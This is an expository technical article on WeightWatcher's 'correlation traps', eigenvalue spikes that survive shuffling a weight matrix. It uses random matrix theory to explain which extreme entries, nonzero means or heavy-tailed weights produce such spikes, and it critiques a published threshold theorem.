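# Correlation traps: eigenvalue spikes that survive shuffling a weight matrix

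## The shuffle test and what counts as a correlation trap

A correlation trap is an unusually large eigenvalue that a neural network's weight matrix still has after its entries are randomly shuffled. A weight matrix is the table of learned numbers inside one layer of a network. Training puts structure into that table, and shuffling should remove the structure and leave something that looks like random noise, but in some layers one or more large eigenvalues remain. WeightWatcher, an open-source program that Charles Martin of Calculation Consulting develops for examining trained networks, counts these eigenvalues and reports them as correlation traps.

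Anyone can download the weights of many large models, but usually without the training data or a record of how training went, so a warning sign that could be read from the weights alone would be useful. Prakash and Martin (2026), in *Detecting overfitting in Neural Networks during long-horizon grokking using Random Matrix Theory*, propose correlation traps as such a sign. They connect traps with overfitting, in which a model fits its training examples but does badly on new ones, though they accept that some traps do no harm. Nearly all the direct evidence comes from Martin and a few co-authors. Judging that evidence requires knowing exactly what the test measures, which in turn requires some random matrix theory, the study of the eigenvalues of matrices filled with random numbers.

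### Weight matrices and their spectra

A fully connected layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix W with N rows and M columns, where N ≥ M (if not, we transpose it). W has M singular values sᵢ, each with a pair of unit vectors uᵢ and vᵢ, and W is the sum of the M matrices sᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ. Each of these matrices has rank one, meaning that all its rows are multiples of a single row. A large singular value means that one of these matrices accounts for a large share of W.

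WeightWatcher works with the M by M matrix X = WᵀW/N. Its eigenvalues are λᵢ = sᵢ²/N, and together they make up the layer's spectrum. One identity is worth keeping in mind:

(1/M) Σ λᵢ = (1/NM) Σ Wᵢⱼ²

The average eigenvalue equals the average squared weight. If the weights have mean zero and standard deviation σ, both averages equal σ². Shuffling doesn't change the average squared weight, so it can't change the average eigenvalue either. It can only change how the same total is distributed among the eigenvalues.

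### The spectrum of pure noise

Suppose that the entries of W are independent random numbers with mean zero, standard deviation σ and tails that are not too heavy. As N and M grow with their ratio Q = N/M fixed, the histogram of eigenvalues settles into one definite curve, which Vladimir Marchenko and Leonid Pastur derived in 1967:

ρ(λ) = (Q / 2πσ²) · √((λ₊ − λ)(λ − λ₋)) / λ, for λ between λ₋ and λ₊

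λ± = σ²(1 ± √(M/N))²

The density is zero outside the two edges. The upper edge, λ₊, is called the bulk edge, and the eigenvalues below it form the bulk. The formula depends on the entries' distribution only through σ, so normal, uniform and coin-flip entries with the same σ all lead to the same curve.

For a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix with σ = 1, √(M/N) = 1, so the eigenvalues run from 0 to the bulk edge at 4. Longer matrices have narrower spectra. Lecture slides from the University of Oxford simulate 5,000 random values for each of 1,000 variables, and for that shape the formula gives a range from 0.31 to 2.09. The edge is also proportional to σ², so reducing the standard deviation from 1 to 0.02 lowers the square matrix's edge from 4 to 0.0016. Whether an eigenvalue is large therefore depends on the shape of its layer and the standard deviation of its weights.

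The law is exact only in the limit of infinite size. In a finite matrix, the largest eigenvalue is close to the bulk edge and varies slightly from one random draw to the next. Mathematicians call this variation Tracy-Widom fluctuation, after the distribution that describes it. *SETOL* (Martin and Hinrichs, 2025), a theoretical monograph on trained layers, gives its size as on the order of M^(−2/3). For normal entries with σ = 1, the largest eigenvalue of a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix averages about 3.97, with a standard deviation of about 0.03. For a 200 by 200 matrix, the figures are roughly 3.91 and 0.09. An eigenvalue of 4.03 in the larger matrix could therefore still be noise, but an eigenvalue of 10 could not.

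In theory, a clearly separated eigenvalue, or spike, shows that a matrix contains something besides well-behaved noise. If one adds a weak pattern to a random matrix, the top eigenvalue behaves as if the pattern were absent, but above a certain strength an outlier separates from the other eigenvalues. Jinho Baik, Gérard Ben Arous and Sandrine Péché described this transition in 2005, and Bloemendal (2011) studied it for further kinds of random matrix in *Finite Rank Perturbations of Random Matrices and Their Continuum Limits*. A pattern below the threshold leaves no spike, so a matrix without one may still contain a pattern.

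The singular vectors of a noise matrix are typically delocalized, meaning that each spreads its squared length over nearly all coordinates, with about 1/M on each. Some traps have localized singular vectors, which have most of their squared length on a few coordinates.

### What a shuffle destroys and what it keeps

The shuffle moves all NM entries of the weight matrix to random positions. A weight that linked the third input to the seventh neuron can end up anywhere in the matrix. This removes any arrangement across rows and columns but keeps the values themselves, so the mean, the variance and the most extreme weights stay the same.

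For example, a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix with +1 throughout its left half and −1 throughout its right half has identical rows, so it has rank one. One eigenvalue is 1,000 and the other 999 are zero. Shuffling the entries keeps half a million of each value, but the rows no longer resemble one another, and the eigenvalues spread out between 0 and about 4. Their average is still 1. Shuffling removes the large eigenvalue because it came entirely from the arrangement of the entries.

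(A shuffled matrix is not strictly a matrix of independent entries, since each value on the list occurs exactly once. With a million entries the resulting dependence is slight, and the Marchenko-Pastur law remains a sensible reference.)

A well-trained layer should show much the same pattern, but less extremely. Martin and co-authors have found, across many published networks, that the original spectrum of such a layer is heavy-tailed: its largest eigenvalues stretch far beyond the bulk and thin out slowly. The individual weights are far less unusual. According to Martin and Hinrichs, they almost always follow something close to a Laplace distribution, whose tails are thin enough for the Marchenko-Pastur law to hold after a shuffle. The spectrum's heavy tail therefore reflects how training has arranged the weights. Their example of a healthy layer, from the image classifier VGG16, has a long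 tail before the shuffle and a compact bulk after it, with the largest shuffled eigenvalue right at the bulk's edge.

For comparison, Martin and Hinrichs show a layer with a trap, where the largest eigenvalue of the shuffled matrix is well above the bulk. The layer's original spectrum looks almost the same as the shuffled one, apart from a small shelf on the right, and they conclude that the layer is badly trained. The original spectrum's resemblance to noise suggests that the layer has learned little. The trap is only the spike in the shuffled spectrum, so a layer whose original spectrum has a long, healthy-looking tail can have one too.

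The test therefore depends only on a layer's shape and its list of weights, not on how training arranged them. Prakash and Martin consider examining the list directly but reject the idea. They argue that any cutoff for a "too large" weight would be arbitrary and would depend on scale and architecture. Fitting a curve to the tail of the weights is unreliable, because the histogram can resemble a Laplace distribution at one stage of training and a power law at another. A cutoff on single weights would also miss cases in which several moderately large ones produce a spike together. The argument has some force, since the bulk edge provides a threshold that adjusts to each layer, but the procedure still involves some arbitrary choices.

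### How WeightWatcher counts traps

Prakash and Martin set the procedure out in five steps:

1. Take the weight matrix of one layer from a saved copy of the model.
2. Shuffle its entries across all positions.
3. Compute the singular values of the shuffled matrix, and from them its spectrum.
4. Fit the Marchenko-Pastur law to that spectrum, which yields a value for σ and hence the bulk edge.
5. Count the eigenvalues that exceed the bulk edge plus an allowance for Tracy-Widom fluctuations.

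A user gets all this by switching on the program's `randomize` option. The result appears in the `num_rand_spikes` column, according to the tool's documentation, reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *The WeightWatcher tool for predicting the accuracy of Deep Neural Networks*.

The fourth step requires the most judgement. *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking*, an earlier paper by Prakash and Martin (February 2026), explains that WeightWatcher searches for the value of σ² whose curve best fits the bulk of the shuffled spectrum. Calculating σ from the weights themselves would give a different result whenever there is a spike. Suppose that a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix has a bulk with σ = 1 and one eigenvalue of 1,000. By the identity above, that eigenvalue raises the average squared weight from 1 to 2. A σ calculated from the weights would then put the bulk edge at 8 and miss a second spike at 6,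 whereas fitting the bulk alone keeps the edge at 4 and counts that spike.

The count now depends on the quality of the fit. If the fitted σ is too low, the edge is too low as well, and noise eigenvalues are counted as traps. With a σ of 0.95 where the true value is 1, the edge of the same matrix falls from 4 to 3.61. About 1.3 per cent of a Marchenko-Pastur bulk lies above that point, so the program would find roughly a dozen "traps" in a matrix that contains none. If σ is too high, the program misses real spikes. At 1.1 the edge rises to 4.84, and any real spike below that is not counted. Such errors don't affect whether an eigenvalue of several hundred is counted, but they do matter for the total, particularly where many of the counted eigenvalues lie close to the edge.

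The February paper contains a doubtful fit. Prakash and Martin supplement the count with a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, here those of the shuffled spectrum and its fitted curve. They treat a large gap as further support for a trap. For one layer of a small image classifier, shortly before its accuracy on new images collapses, the test gives a p-value of about 4 × 10⁻¹³. By the usual formula, a p-value that small requires a gap of about 0.27 for the layer's 200 eigenvalues, but a single spike can account for only 0.005. Most of the mismatch must therefore lie in the bulk, where the curve should fit best, so the test result is evidence of a poor fit rather than of a trap. The reported spike still counts as a trap because it is too far out for any plausible edge to include it.

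The version 0.6.4 release notes, collected in Safety's *Weightwatcher*, list a function that rescales the eigenvalues and returns the scale factor. Rescaling before the fit doesn't change how many eigenvalues count as spikes, because the fitted σ², the edge and a properly scaled allowance all change by the same factor as the eigenvalues. However, a fitted σ close to 1 is then not necessarily the standard deviation of the raw weights.

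Centring (subtracting the average weight from every entry) would matter more, but the five-step procedure does not include it. Martin and Hinrichs mention it only as something that may help when a layer's mean has drifted during training. The Marchenko-Pastur law assumes a mean of zero, and shuffling preserves the mean, so a common offset in all the weights is one possible cause of a spike that remains after shuffling.

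The fifth step needs a cutoff, and the published definitions differ slightly. Martin and Hinrichs ask for eigenvalues much larger than the bulk edge in their list of steps, but their description of the program requires only that an eigenvalue exceed the edge plus the Tracy-Widom allowance. Prakash and Martin use the second rule and define the allowance as the scale of the fluctuations, without giving a significance level. The strictness of this rule depends on how one defines the scale. In the standard units of the Tracy-Widom distribution, one unit is about 0.025 for the 1,000 by 1,000 matrix, and the largest eigenvalue of pure normal noise is more than one unit above the edge in about one matrix out of twenty. With an allowance of one unit, a network with a hundred layers would show about five traps by chance. We can therefore conclude very little from a layer with a single trap just past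 the edge, and we learn more from a count of traps if the sizes of the eigenvalues are reported with it.

The shuffle is random, so repeating it on the same layer can give a slightly different count. When Prakash and Martin repeated it, the counts changed a little but stayed clearly above zero wherever they had been clearly above zero before. In layers without stable traps, a repeat occasionally produced a stray detection, as expected from noise near the cutoff.

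### The name and its history

Researchers were comparing trained layers with random matrices before the idea of a correlation trap was introduced. Martin and Michael Mahoney based a theory of "heavy-tailed self-regularization" on this comparison, published in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* in 2021. Meng's *Impact of classification difficulty on the weight matrices spectra in Deep Learning* also uses it, and treats a spectrum far from the Marchenko-Pastur law, or a largest eigenvalue outside the Tracy-Widom range, as strong evidence of regular structure in the weights. These studies look for spikes in the original, unshuffled matrix and generally consider them a good sign.

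WeightWatcher first used the shuffled matrix as a control. The documentation for version 0.4, preserved in dpsnewailab's *Weight Watcher*, recommends shuffling to make a layer's true correlations visible by contrast. The program could already fit the Marchenko-Pastur law to the shuffled spectrum and count its spikes, but the documentation attaches no special meaning to the count. By version 0.7.5.5, the documentation called such a spike a "Correlation Trap" and a possible symptom of overfitting, and the program could remove it with a transform called SVDSharpness. The same documentation lists *SETOL* as still in progress, so the term was in use before Martin and Hinrichs defined it in section 3.3.1 of that work in July 2025. Prakash and Martin cite *SETOL* as the term's origin.

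The name "correlation trap" is misleading because it suggests a correlation among the weights, which the shuffle has just removed. Prakash and Martin add to the confusion when they write that these outliers indicate "structured, non-random correlations" in the layer. The name reflects a hypothesis about the original, unshuffled matrix. Martin and Hinrichs suspect that whatever causes the spike may also "trap" the useful correlations there and keep them from forming a proper heavy tail. They do not claim to understand fully where traps come from, or that every trap goes with poor performance. Prakash and Martin call the term operational, and it seems safest to read it that way, as a label for whatever the five steps detect.

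### Grokking, anti-grokking and alpha

Most experiments on traps use a setting known as grokking. The network first learns its training examples almost perfectly while its accuracy on unseen test examples stays low, sometimes near chance. After many more training steps, test accuracy rises sharply. Alethea Power and colleagues described the effect in 2022, in small networks that learned arithmetic-like tasks. Prakash and Martin continued training well beyond this point and observed a third phase, which they call anti-grokking, where test accuracy falls again while training accuracy stays near perfect. The first and third phases can look alike on accuracy alone, but by the third the network has found and then lost a solution that works on new examples. Prakash and Martin also distinguish anti-grokking, where the data stay the same, from "ungrokking", an earlier term for what happens when a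 network that has grokked goes on to train on a smaller data set.

The other quantity that recurs in these studies is WeightWatcher alpha, and it belongs to the unshuffled layer. The program assumes that above some starting point λ_min the density of eigenvalues falls off as a power law, λ^(−α), and estimates the exponent by maximum likelihood. With n eigenvalues in the tail, the standard estimate is

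α = 1 + n / Σ ln(λᵢ / λ_min)

The program picks the λ_min for which the fitted power law lies closest to the actual tail, measured by Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance. The result is sensitive to this choice, because a λ_min that is too large leaves only a short piece of the tail to fit and makes alpha too high.

A small alpha means a heavy tail. In the theory of Martin and his co-authors, well-trained layers have an alpha between 2 and 6, with 2 as the ideal. A value above 6 is a sign that a layer has learned too little, and a value below 2 is a sign that it has overfitted. Martin and Hinrichs report that 80 to 90 per cent of layers in large, well-trained networks fall between 2 and 6. These patterns are empirical and have exceptions. Prakash and Martin acknowledge that some very good models have layers with an alpha far above 2, and that a model with an alpha near 2 can still generalize badly.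 Alpha describes the tail of the eigenvalues, not of the weights themselves, and that tail can be heavy even when no single weight is unusual. Traps can also affect alpha in practice. Whatever produces a spike in the shuffled matrix may also put a large eigenvalue into the original one, and Martin and Hinrichs warn that this can spoil the power-law fit and produce a spurious alpha.

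## Matrices built by hand: what can leave a spike after shuffling

Shuffling keeps only a layer's shape and its list of weights, so every correlation trap must come from something in that list. One can find out what by building matrices with known contents, shuffling them and calculating their eigenvalues. Each example below starts from normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ and is a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix unless another size is given. Eigenvalues are in units of σ², so the bulk edge is at 4.

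### A single large entry

Adding a large number θ to one entry of a noise matrix is the same as adding a matrix whose only nonzero entry is θ. This component therefore has rank one, and its only nonzero singular value, θ, is its strength. Shuffling moves the large entry, but the matrix is still noise plus one large entry, so its spectrum looks much the same before and after.

Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi (2011), in *The singular values and vectors of low rank perturbations*, calculate what a rank-one component does to the largest singular value of a noise matrix. For any number z above the noise's own largest singular value, they define a function D(z) as the product of two averages. One is the average of z/(z² − sᵢ²) over the singular values sᵢ of the noise. The other is the same average with zeros added to the list until it is as long as the matrix's longer side. They prove that a separate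 singular value appears at the point z where

D(z) = 1/θ²

D is highest at the edge of the noise and falls towards zero as z grows. For a strong component, 1/θ² is small and the equation has a solution. For a weak one, 1/θ² is greater than D's maximum, so the equation has no solution and the largest singular value stays at the edge.

In their scaling, where the entries have variance 1/N, D equals √(N/M) at the edge, and the component must therefore exceed (M/N)^(1/4). Multiplying by σ√N converts this to the scale of W:

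θ > σ(NM)^(1/4)

This is the detachment threshold. Above it, the squared singular value is

s² = (θ² + σ²N)(θ² + σ²M) / θ²

and dividing by N gives the eigenvalue of X. Exactly at the threshold the formula gives σ²(√N + √M)², which is N times the bulk edge, so the spike emerges from the edge gradually as θ increases. Multiplying out the brackets shows where its size comes from:

s² = θ² + σ²N + σ²M + σ⁴NM/θ²

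The first term is the square of the large entry. The next two are the squared lengths of the rest of its column and the rest of its row. The last term shrinks as the entry grows.

The theorem covers any fixed component if the noise is normal. For other noise it requires a component that points in a random direction, which a single entry does not. Biroli, Bouchaud and Potters, in *On the top eigenvalue of heavy-tailed random matrices*, treat this case with a physicist's calculation for one exceptional entry among independent ones. They take a symmetric noise matrix, scaled so that its spectrum ends at 2, and add S to one entry and its mirror image. They look for an eigenvector that is large on the two corresponding coordinates and small everywhere else. The large coordinates affect the small ones through the noise, which in turn add a correction K, making the eigenvalue S + K. The equations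 are consistent only if K = 1/S and S is greater than 1. For smaller S, no such eigenvector exists and the top eigenvalue stays at 2. For rectangular matrices with entries of unit variance, the same method gives the threshold (NM)^(1/4) and the same formula for the eigenvalue.

For a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix, the threshold is 31.6σ. The table shows the effect of larger entries. Its last column uses a further result of Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi. For square matrices, a share 1 − σ²N/θ² of the singular vector's squared length lies along the added component, which here is a single coordinate.

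| Size of the entry | Largest eigenvalue | Share of the vector on one coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| 31.6σ or less | 4 (the bulk edge) | none |
| 35σ | 4.04 | 18% |
| 40σ | 4.23 | 38% |
| 50σ | 4.90 | 60% |
| 63.2σ | 6.25 | 75% |
| 100σ | 12.1 | 90% |
| 200σ | 42.0 | 97.5% |

These are limits for large matrices, and a real test also needs a margin for noise. If that margin is one Tracy-Widom unit (about 0.025 at this size), an entry must reach roughly 34σ before its eigenvalue typically counts as a trap.

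Ordinary weights are far smaller than this. The largest of a million normal values is typically about 5σ from the mean. Trained weights are usually closer to a Laplace distribution than a normal one, and the largest of a million Laplace values is about 10σ from the mean. The margin is narrower in smaller layers, because the threshold for a square matrix grows as the square root of its width, while the largest normal or Laplace value grows far more slowly. In a 32 by 32 matrix, the threshold is only 5.7σ and the largest of the 1,024 Laplace values is typically about 5.3σ, so ordinary weights in very small layers can come close to producing a spike.

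### The published threshold is too high

Prakash and Martin also state, in Theorem 1 in an appendix to their February 2026 paper, that a single entry larger than σ(√N + √M) guarantees an eigenvalue beyond the bulk edge. For a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix, this threshold is 63.2σ.

The proof is correct. For any unit vector x, xᵀXx is at most the largest eigenvalue of X. The proof uses the x that picks out the column with the large entry, so xᵀXx is the squared length of that column divided by N, which is at least the squared entry divided by N. If that last quantity exceeds the bulk edge, so does the largest eigenvalue.

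Such an entry is sufficient, but so is a much smaller one. At 63.2σ, the proof guarantees only that the eigenvalue is at least 4. Counting the other entries in the column raises this bound to 5, and the true value is 6.25 because the best vector also uses the row. For a square matrix, the theorem's condition is exactly twice the detachment threshold. In general, the ratio is (N/M)^(1/4) + (M/N)^(1/4), which is never below 2 and reaches 2.5 when a layer is sixteen times as long as it is wide.

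After the proof, Prakash and Martin wrongly state that, for noise plus a rank-one component, an eigenvalue separates precisely at this strength, and they identify their condition with the transition that Baik, Ben Arous and Péché described. They divide the strength by √N and require the square of the result to exceed σ²(1 + √(M/N))², which is the position of the bulk edge. In the same units, a spike appears at a squared strength of σ²√(M/N), which is a quarter as large for a square matrix. The mistake doesn't affect their trap counts, which come from the spectrum. But anyone who used the theorem to decide whether a particular weight could explain a trap would wrongly rule out every weight between 31.6σ and 63.2σ.

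### The same learned pattern can leave no traps or sixteen

Now suppose training has added a rank-one pattern of strength 200σ to the noise. Before shuffling, the pattern produces one eigenvalue at about 42, no matter which entries hold its weights. What remains after shuffling depends entirely on how the pattern spreads its strength over the entries.

If the pattern is spread evenly over the whole matrix, with equal numbers of positive and negative signs along the rows and columns, it adds either +0.2σ or −0.2σ to each of the million entries. Shuffling scatters these additions and so removes the layer's strongest direction, as the test is meant to do. Their only remaining effect is to raise the standard deviation of the entries from σ to 1.02σ, which moves the bulk edge from 4 to 4.16 and leaves no spike.

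Concentrating the same pattern in a block of four rows and four columns adds 50σ to each of sixteen entries. The unshuffled spectrum still has one spike at about 42, since the sixteen entries form a single rank-one component. Shuffling usually scatters them across different rows and columns, so each becomes a separate component of strength 50σ, which exceeds the threshold. The shuffled matrix then has about sixteen spikes, between roughly 4.3 and 5.5, instead of one at 42. In about one shuffle out of five, two entries land in the same row or column and form a single component of strength 50√2σ, or 70.7σ, which usually reduces the count to fifteen.

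One learned direction has therefore produced no traps in one layer and sixteen in another. The trap count roughly measures how many very large entries a layer has, not how many things the layer has memorized. The size of a trap is also a poor guide to what the layer has memorized, because the sixteen small spikes come from one very large component of the original layer.

### Several moderately large entries

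In their May 2026 paper, Prakash and Martin report that in networks whose test accuracy has collapsed, a localized trap more often comes from the combined squares of a small group of large or moderately large weights than from one enormous weight. The block example shows how large weights can do this when each one is above the threshold. Weights below the threshold are less likely to produce a trap, because shuffling separates them.

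If a matrix has fifty entries of 25σ, none is large enough to produce a spike alone. But two that land in the same row or column form a rank-one component of strength 25√2σ, or 35.4σ, for which the formula gives an eigenvalue of 4.05. Any two entries share a row or column with a probability of about 0.002, and fifty entries form 1,225 pairs, so a shuffle produces about 2.5 such pairs on average. About 9 per cent of shuffles produce none, and about 10 per cent produce five or more. By this estimate, the trap count would vary from shuffle to shuffle even if the layer's weights had not changed.

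This calculation is only approximate, though, because the threshold formula assumes only a few added components. Fifty is 5 per cent of the matrix's width, and near the threshold their effects add up. For a very large matrix with the same proportion of such entries, free probability (the theory of how the spectra of independent random matrices combine) gives 4.23 as the top of the spectrum, even if no two entries share a row or column. In a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix, between one and four eigenvalues would then pass the cutoff, depending on the fitted σ. The eigenvalue from a pair that shares a row or column would be hard to tell from these. Moderately large entries can therefore produce traps together, but the traps lie close to the edge and their number is unstable.

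A trap that lies far beyond the edge and appears in every shuffle can't depend on two moderate weights landing in the same row or column by chance. Some single weight must be above the threshold, or the layer's average must be wrong in a way described below. Chance pairings matter more in smaller layers. In a 200 by 200 matrix, two given entries share a row or column in about 1 per cent of shuffles, and they need to be only 10σ each to produce a spike.

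A trap may seem to come from several weights even when each would have been enough to produce one. The sixteen entries of 50σ have almost the same strength, so their eigenvalues would nearly coincide without the noise. The noise mixes their singular vectors, which spreads each trap vector over many of the sixteen coordinates instead of concentrating it on one. A trap vector with several large coordinates therefore doesn't show that the weights behind it could produce a trap only together.

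### An average that is not zero

A spike can also survive without any unusual weight. Add the same small number m to every entry. The addition is a constant matrix, which has rank one and strength m√(NM), and shuffling cannot alter it because all its entries are equal. It detaches when

|m| > σ / (NM)^(1/4)

The threshold for a spike is σ times (NM)^(1/4) for a single extreme entry, and σ divided by (NM)^(1/4) for the average of the entries. In a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix, the average therefore needs to be only about 0.032σ from zero. An average of 0.05σ gives an eigenvalue of 4.9, the same as a single entry of 50σ, and an average of 0.1σ gives 12.1.

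A shift of 0.05σ would be practically invisible on a histogram of the weights, but it is far too large to be an accident of sampling. The average of a million independent values with mean zero varies by only about 0.001σ, so even 0.032σ is 32 standard errors from zero. The shift needed to produce a spike also shrinks as layers grow, to 0.016σ in a matrix 4,096 entries wide.

Whether the diffuse pattern of strength 200σ leaves a trap depends on its signs. With balanced signs, it disappeared after shuffling. If every sign is positive, the pattern adds 0.2σ to every entry and the shuffle leaves its eigenvalue at 42. The learned pattern is equally strong in both layers and changes each weight by the same magnitude.

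Prakash and Martin combine two of these causes. The conclusion of their February paper describes traps as rank-one or larger disturbances of the weight matrix that cause "a large mean-shift" in the distribution of its entries. Such a disturbance need not shift the mean much. One entry of 50σ among a million changes the average by 0.00005σ, and an entry would have to be about 31,600σ to move the average as far as the mean threshold. Their remark makes more sense for small samples of weights. In a square matrix, an entry exactly at the detachment threshold shifts its row's average by one standard error, so averages over small groups of weights do become erratic. But the appendix to the same paper attributes traps to extreme entries, and a reader diagnosing a layer needs to distinguish the two explanations.

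### Weights with heavy tails

A sufficiently heavy-tailed distribution produces large entries without anyone planting them. Suppose the probability of a weight's absolute value exceeding x falls off as x^(−μ), where μ is the entry tail exponent (not WeightWatcher alpha). The largest of NM such weights is of order σ(NM)^(1/μ). Biroli and colleagues compare this with the threshold, σ(NM)^(1/4). If μ is less than 4, the largest entry grows faster than the threshold as the matrix gets bigger, so spikes are bound to appear. If μ is greater than 4, it grows more slowly, and spikes become rare in large enough matrices.

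Student's t distribution is a convenient example because its tail exponent equals its number of degrees of freedom. With three degrees of freedom, a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix has on average about 13 entries above 31.6 standard deviations. The largest entry is typically around 75 standard deviations and gives an eigenvalue of about 7.8. The matrix contains no pattern, planted or otherwise, yet the test would report roughly a dozen traps.

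Biroli and colleagues had financial data in mind, where an exponent between 3 and 5 is common for daily returns. For 500 series of 1,000 observations each and an exponent of 3, they estimate a top eigenvalue of about 8, compared with a bulk edge of 2.914. An analyst could easily mistake this eigenvalue for a sign of real correlation among the series, but they describe such eigenvalues as having "no information content".

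Mathematicians had identified the same boundary in terms of the fourth moment, the average of the entries' fourth powers. For a power-law tail, this moment is finite only if μ is greater than 4. *Implicit vs. explicit regularization for high-dimensional gradient descent* (2025) summarizes the classical results. Yin, Bai and Krishnaiah proved in 1988 that the largest eigenvalue converges almost surely to the bulk edge if the entries are independent with mean zero and a finite fourth moment. Bai, Silverstein and Yin showed in *A note on the largest eigenvalue* (1988) that this almost-sure convergence fails when the fourth moment is infinite.

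Convergence in probability, which allows occasional exceptions that become rarer as the matrix grows, requires slightly less than a finite fourth moment. Silverstein (1989) proved in *On the weak limit of the largest eigenvalue* that the largest eigenvalue converges in this sense if and only if the entries have mean zero and n⁴ times the probability that an entry reaches n in absolute value goes to zero as n grows. The two causes of a spike that need no planted entry, a nonzero mean and a tail exponent below 4, violate the first and second conditions respectively. *A necessary and sufficient condition for edge universality* (2016) gives the condition for the largest eigenvalue to also have Tracy-Widom fluctuations. This too is a tail condition slightly weaker than a finite fourth moment, and some distributions with an infinite fourth moment satisfy it.

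In *Poisson convergence for the largest eigenvalues of Heavy Tailed Random Matrices*, Auffinger, Ben Arous and Péché (2007) proved that below the boundary, for any exponent less than 4, the largest eigenvalues of WWᵀ have the same limiting distribution as the squares of the largest entries. The reason is easiest to see in their proof for exponents below 2, which relies on where the large entries fall. With probability approaching one, no row contains two of the very largest entries, and in a row that has one, the other entries together add up to much less. Each very large entry therefore produces its own eigenvalue. This argument no longer works for exponents from 2 to 4, so there they separate the entries by size and estimate high powers of the matrix.

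They require the entries to have mean zero only when the exponent μ is 2 or more. In a square matrix of width n, a fixed average m has strength mn, while the largest entry is of order n^(2/μ). The largest entry grows faster than mn when μ is below 2, so the average hardly matters. Above 2, mn grows faster, and a nonzero average would produce the largest eigenvalue.

A finite matrix can still have a spike when the exponent is just above 4. About 15 per cent of 1,000 by 1,000 Student's t matrices with five degrees of freedom have an entry above the threshold. Biroli and colleagues simulated symmetric matrices with an exponent of 5 and a larger share of the probability in the tail. At a width of 1,000, the largest entry was above the threshold in 75.2 per cent of cases. In theory these spikes vanish as the matrix grows, but very slowly.

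Prakash and Martin allow for power-law tails in trained weights with an exponent of about 2 or more, and they stress that their mechanism "does not require exponent < 2". For the largest eigenvalue, however, the critical exponent is 4. Below 2, the variance is infinite and the Marchenko-Pastur law fails for the whole spectrum. Between 2 and 4, the bulk follows the law and spikes stick out beyond it, which is what a correlation trap looks like. So a tail exponent of 2.5 or 3 would fully explain the traps in a layer without invoking trapped correlations. A true Laplace distribution would not explain any of the traps, because all its moments are finite.

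For a single trained layer, the difference between a heavy tail and a few planted entries may not be meaningful, because the test is applied to one finite list of weights. If thirteen of them are above the threshold, the test will find about thirteen spikes, whether those weights are the end of a smooth power law or stand apart from the rest.

### Telling the causes apart

The trap's singular vector distinguishes a trap caused by an extreme entry from one caused by a nonzero average. For an entry of 50σ, 60 per cent of the vector's squared length is on one coordinate, and the rest is spread over the other 999. An average of 0.05σ adds a constant component of the same strength, so the trap has the same eigenvalue and 60 per cent of the vector's squared length is again along that component. This share is divided equally among all 1,000 coordinates, with 0.06 per cent on each.

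Biroli and colleagues measure the difference by adding up the fourth powers of the vector's coordinates. The sum is 1 for a vector with one nonzero coordinate, 1/M for a vector whose M coordinates are all equal, and about 3/M for a typical noise vector. In the example above, the extreme entry gives about 0.36 and the average gives between 0.001 and 0.003. In their simulations with a tail exponent of 4, the sum followed the predicted curve as the largest entry grew. The vector was spread out when that entry was below the threshold and became steadily more localized above it.

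Prakash and Martin make the same distinction in different terms, using "condensation" alongside localization for cases where the vector is diffuse but its eigenvalue dominates the spectrum. They compare condensation to the Curie-Weiss model of magnetism, whose interaction matrix has the same value in every position. A nonzero average adds exactly this kind of component to a layer, and it is hard to see what else could leave a diffuse spike far beyond the edge. A uniform shuffle treats all rows and all columns alike, so it cannot favour a particular spread-out pattern of plus and minus signs. The only spread-out pattern it preserves is a constant. If a trap is diffuse, it therefore makes sense to check the layer's mean before theorizing about its correlations.

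Centring the weights and repeating the run removes any spike caused by their mean, but barely changes one caused by an entry of 50σ, because subtracting the mean hardly alters that entry. If spikes remain, one can replace the weights above the detachment threshold with ordinary values from the same layer and shuffle again. Any spikes that still survive must come from many entries just below the threshold or from a poor fit to the bulk.

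Giving every weight a random sign also isolates the effect of the average, because it makes the average almost zero without changing any absolute values. According to the February paper, a large eigenvalue that survives the shuffle must reflect a "pure-magnitude" signal in the weights. This is true when the spike comes from extreme entries but not when it comes from a nonzero average, because random signs would remove that spike without changing any weight's magnitude.

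We can learn about a trap's cause from its vector, but not necessarily about its effect on the network. Prakash and Martin looked for a connection between localization and harm and found only a limited one that varied between experiments. Some individual weights in large language models appear to be indispensable, but a useless weight of the same size would leave an identical spike.

### Could one simply count the large weights?

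If most traps come from extreme entries, a simpler test could list the weights that exceed the detachment threshold, without shuffling the matrix, computing singular values or fitting a curve.

The detachment threshold largely overcomes Prakash and Martin's objection that any such cutoff would be arbitrary. It does depend on scale and architecture, but theory determines how, through σ, N and M, just as it does for the bulk edge. The cutoff is 14.1σ for a 200 by 200 layer, 19.9σ for a 784 by 200 layer, and 64σ for a 4,096 by 4,096 layer. No one has to choose these numbers or fit a tail exponent, so the difficulties that Prakash and Martin describe with fitting the weight histogram don't arise. The formula for s² also predicts the size of each spike. The list takes far less computation than a full set of singular values, and it is the same every time, whereas the trap count can change with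 the shuffle.

Biroli and colleagues found direct evidence that the largest entry determines whether a spike appears. They generated heavy-tailed matrices with an exponent of 5 and kept only those whose largest entry was below 95 per cent of the threshold. The top eigenvalues of these matrices agreed well with the Tracy-Widom distribution, as they would if the entries were not heavy-tailed. Other exponents gave similar agreement. They conjecture that this holds whenever every entry is strictly below the threshold.

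Prakash and Martin also argue, correctly, that a cutoff on single weights could not distinguish a general growth of large weights from a truly condensed, harmful component. The shuffle can't distinguish them either. In the layer with sixteen entries of 50σ in one block, those entries form a single strong direction, while the same sixteen values scattered at random in another layer are unrelated. Both layers contain the same weights, so their shuffled copies are statistically indistinguishable. The shuffle removes any information about how the weights work together before the program computes any eigenvalues.

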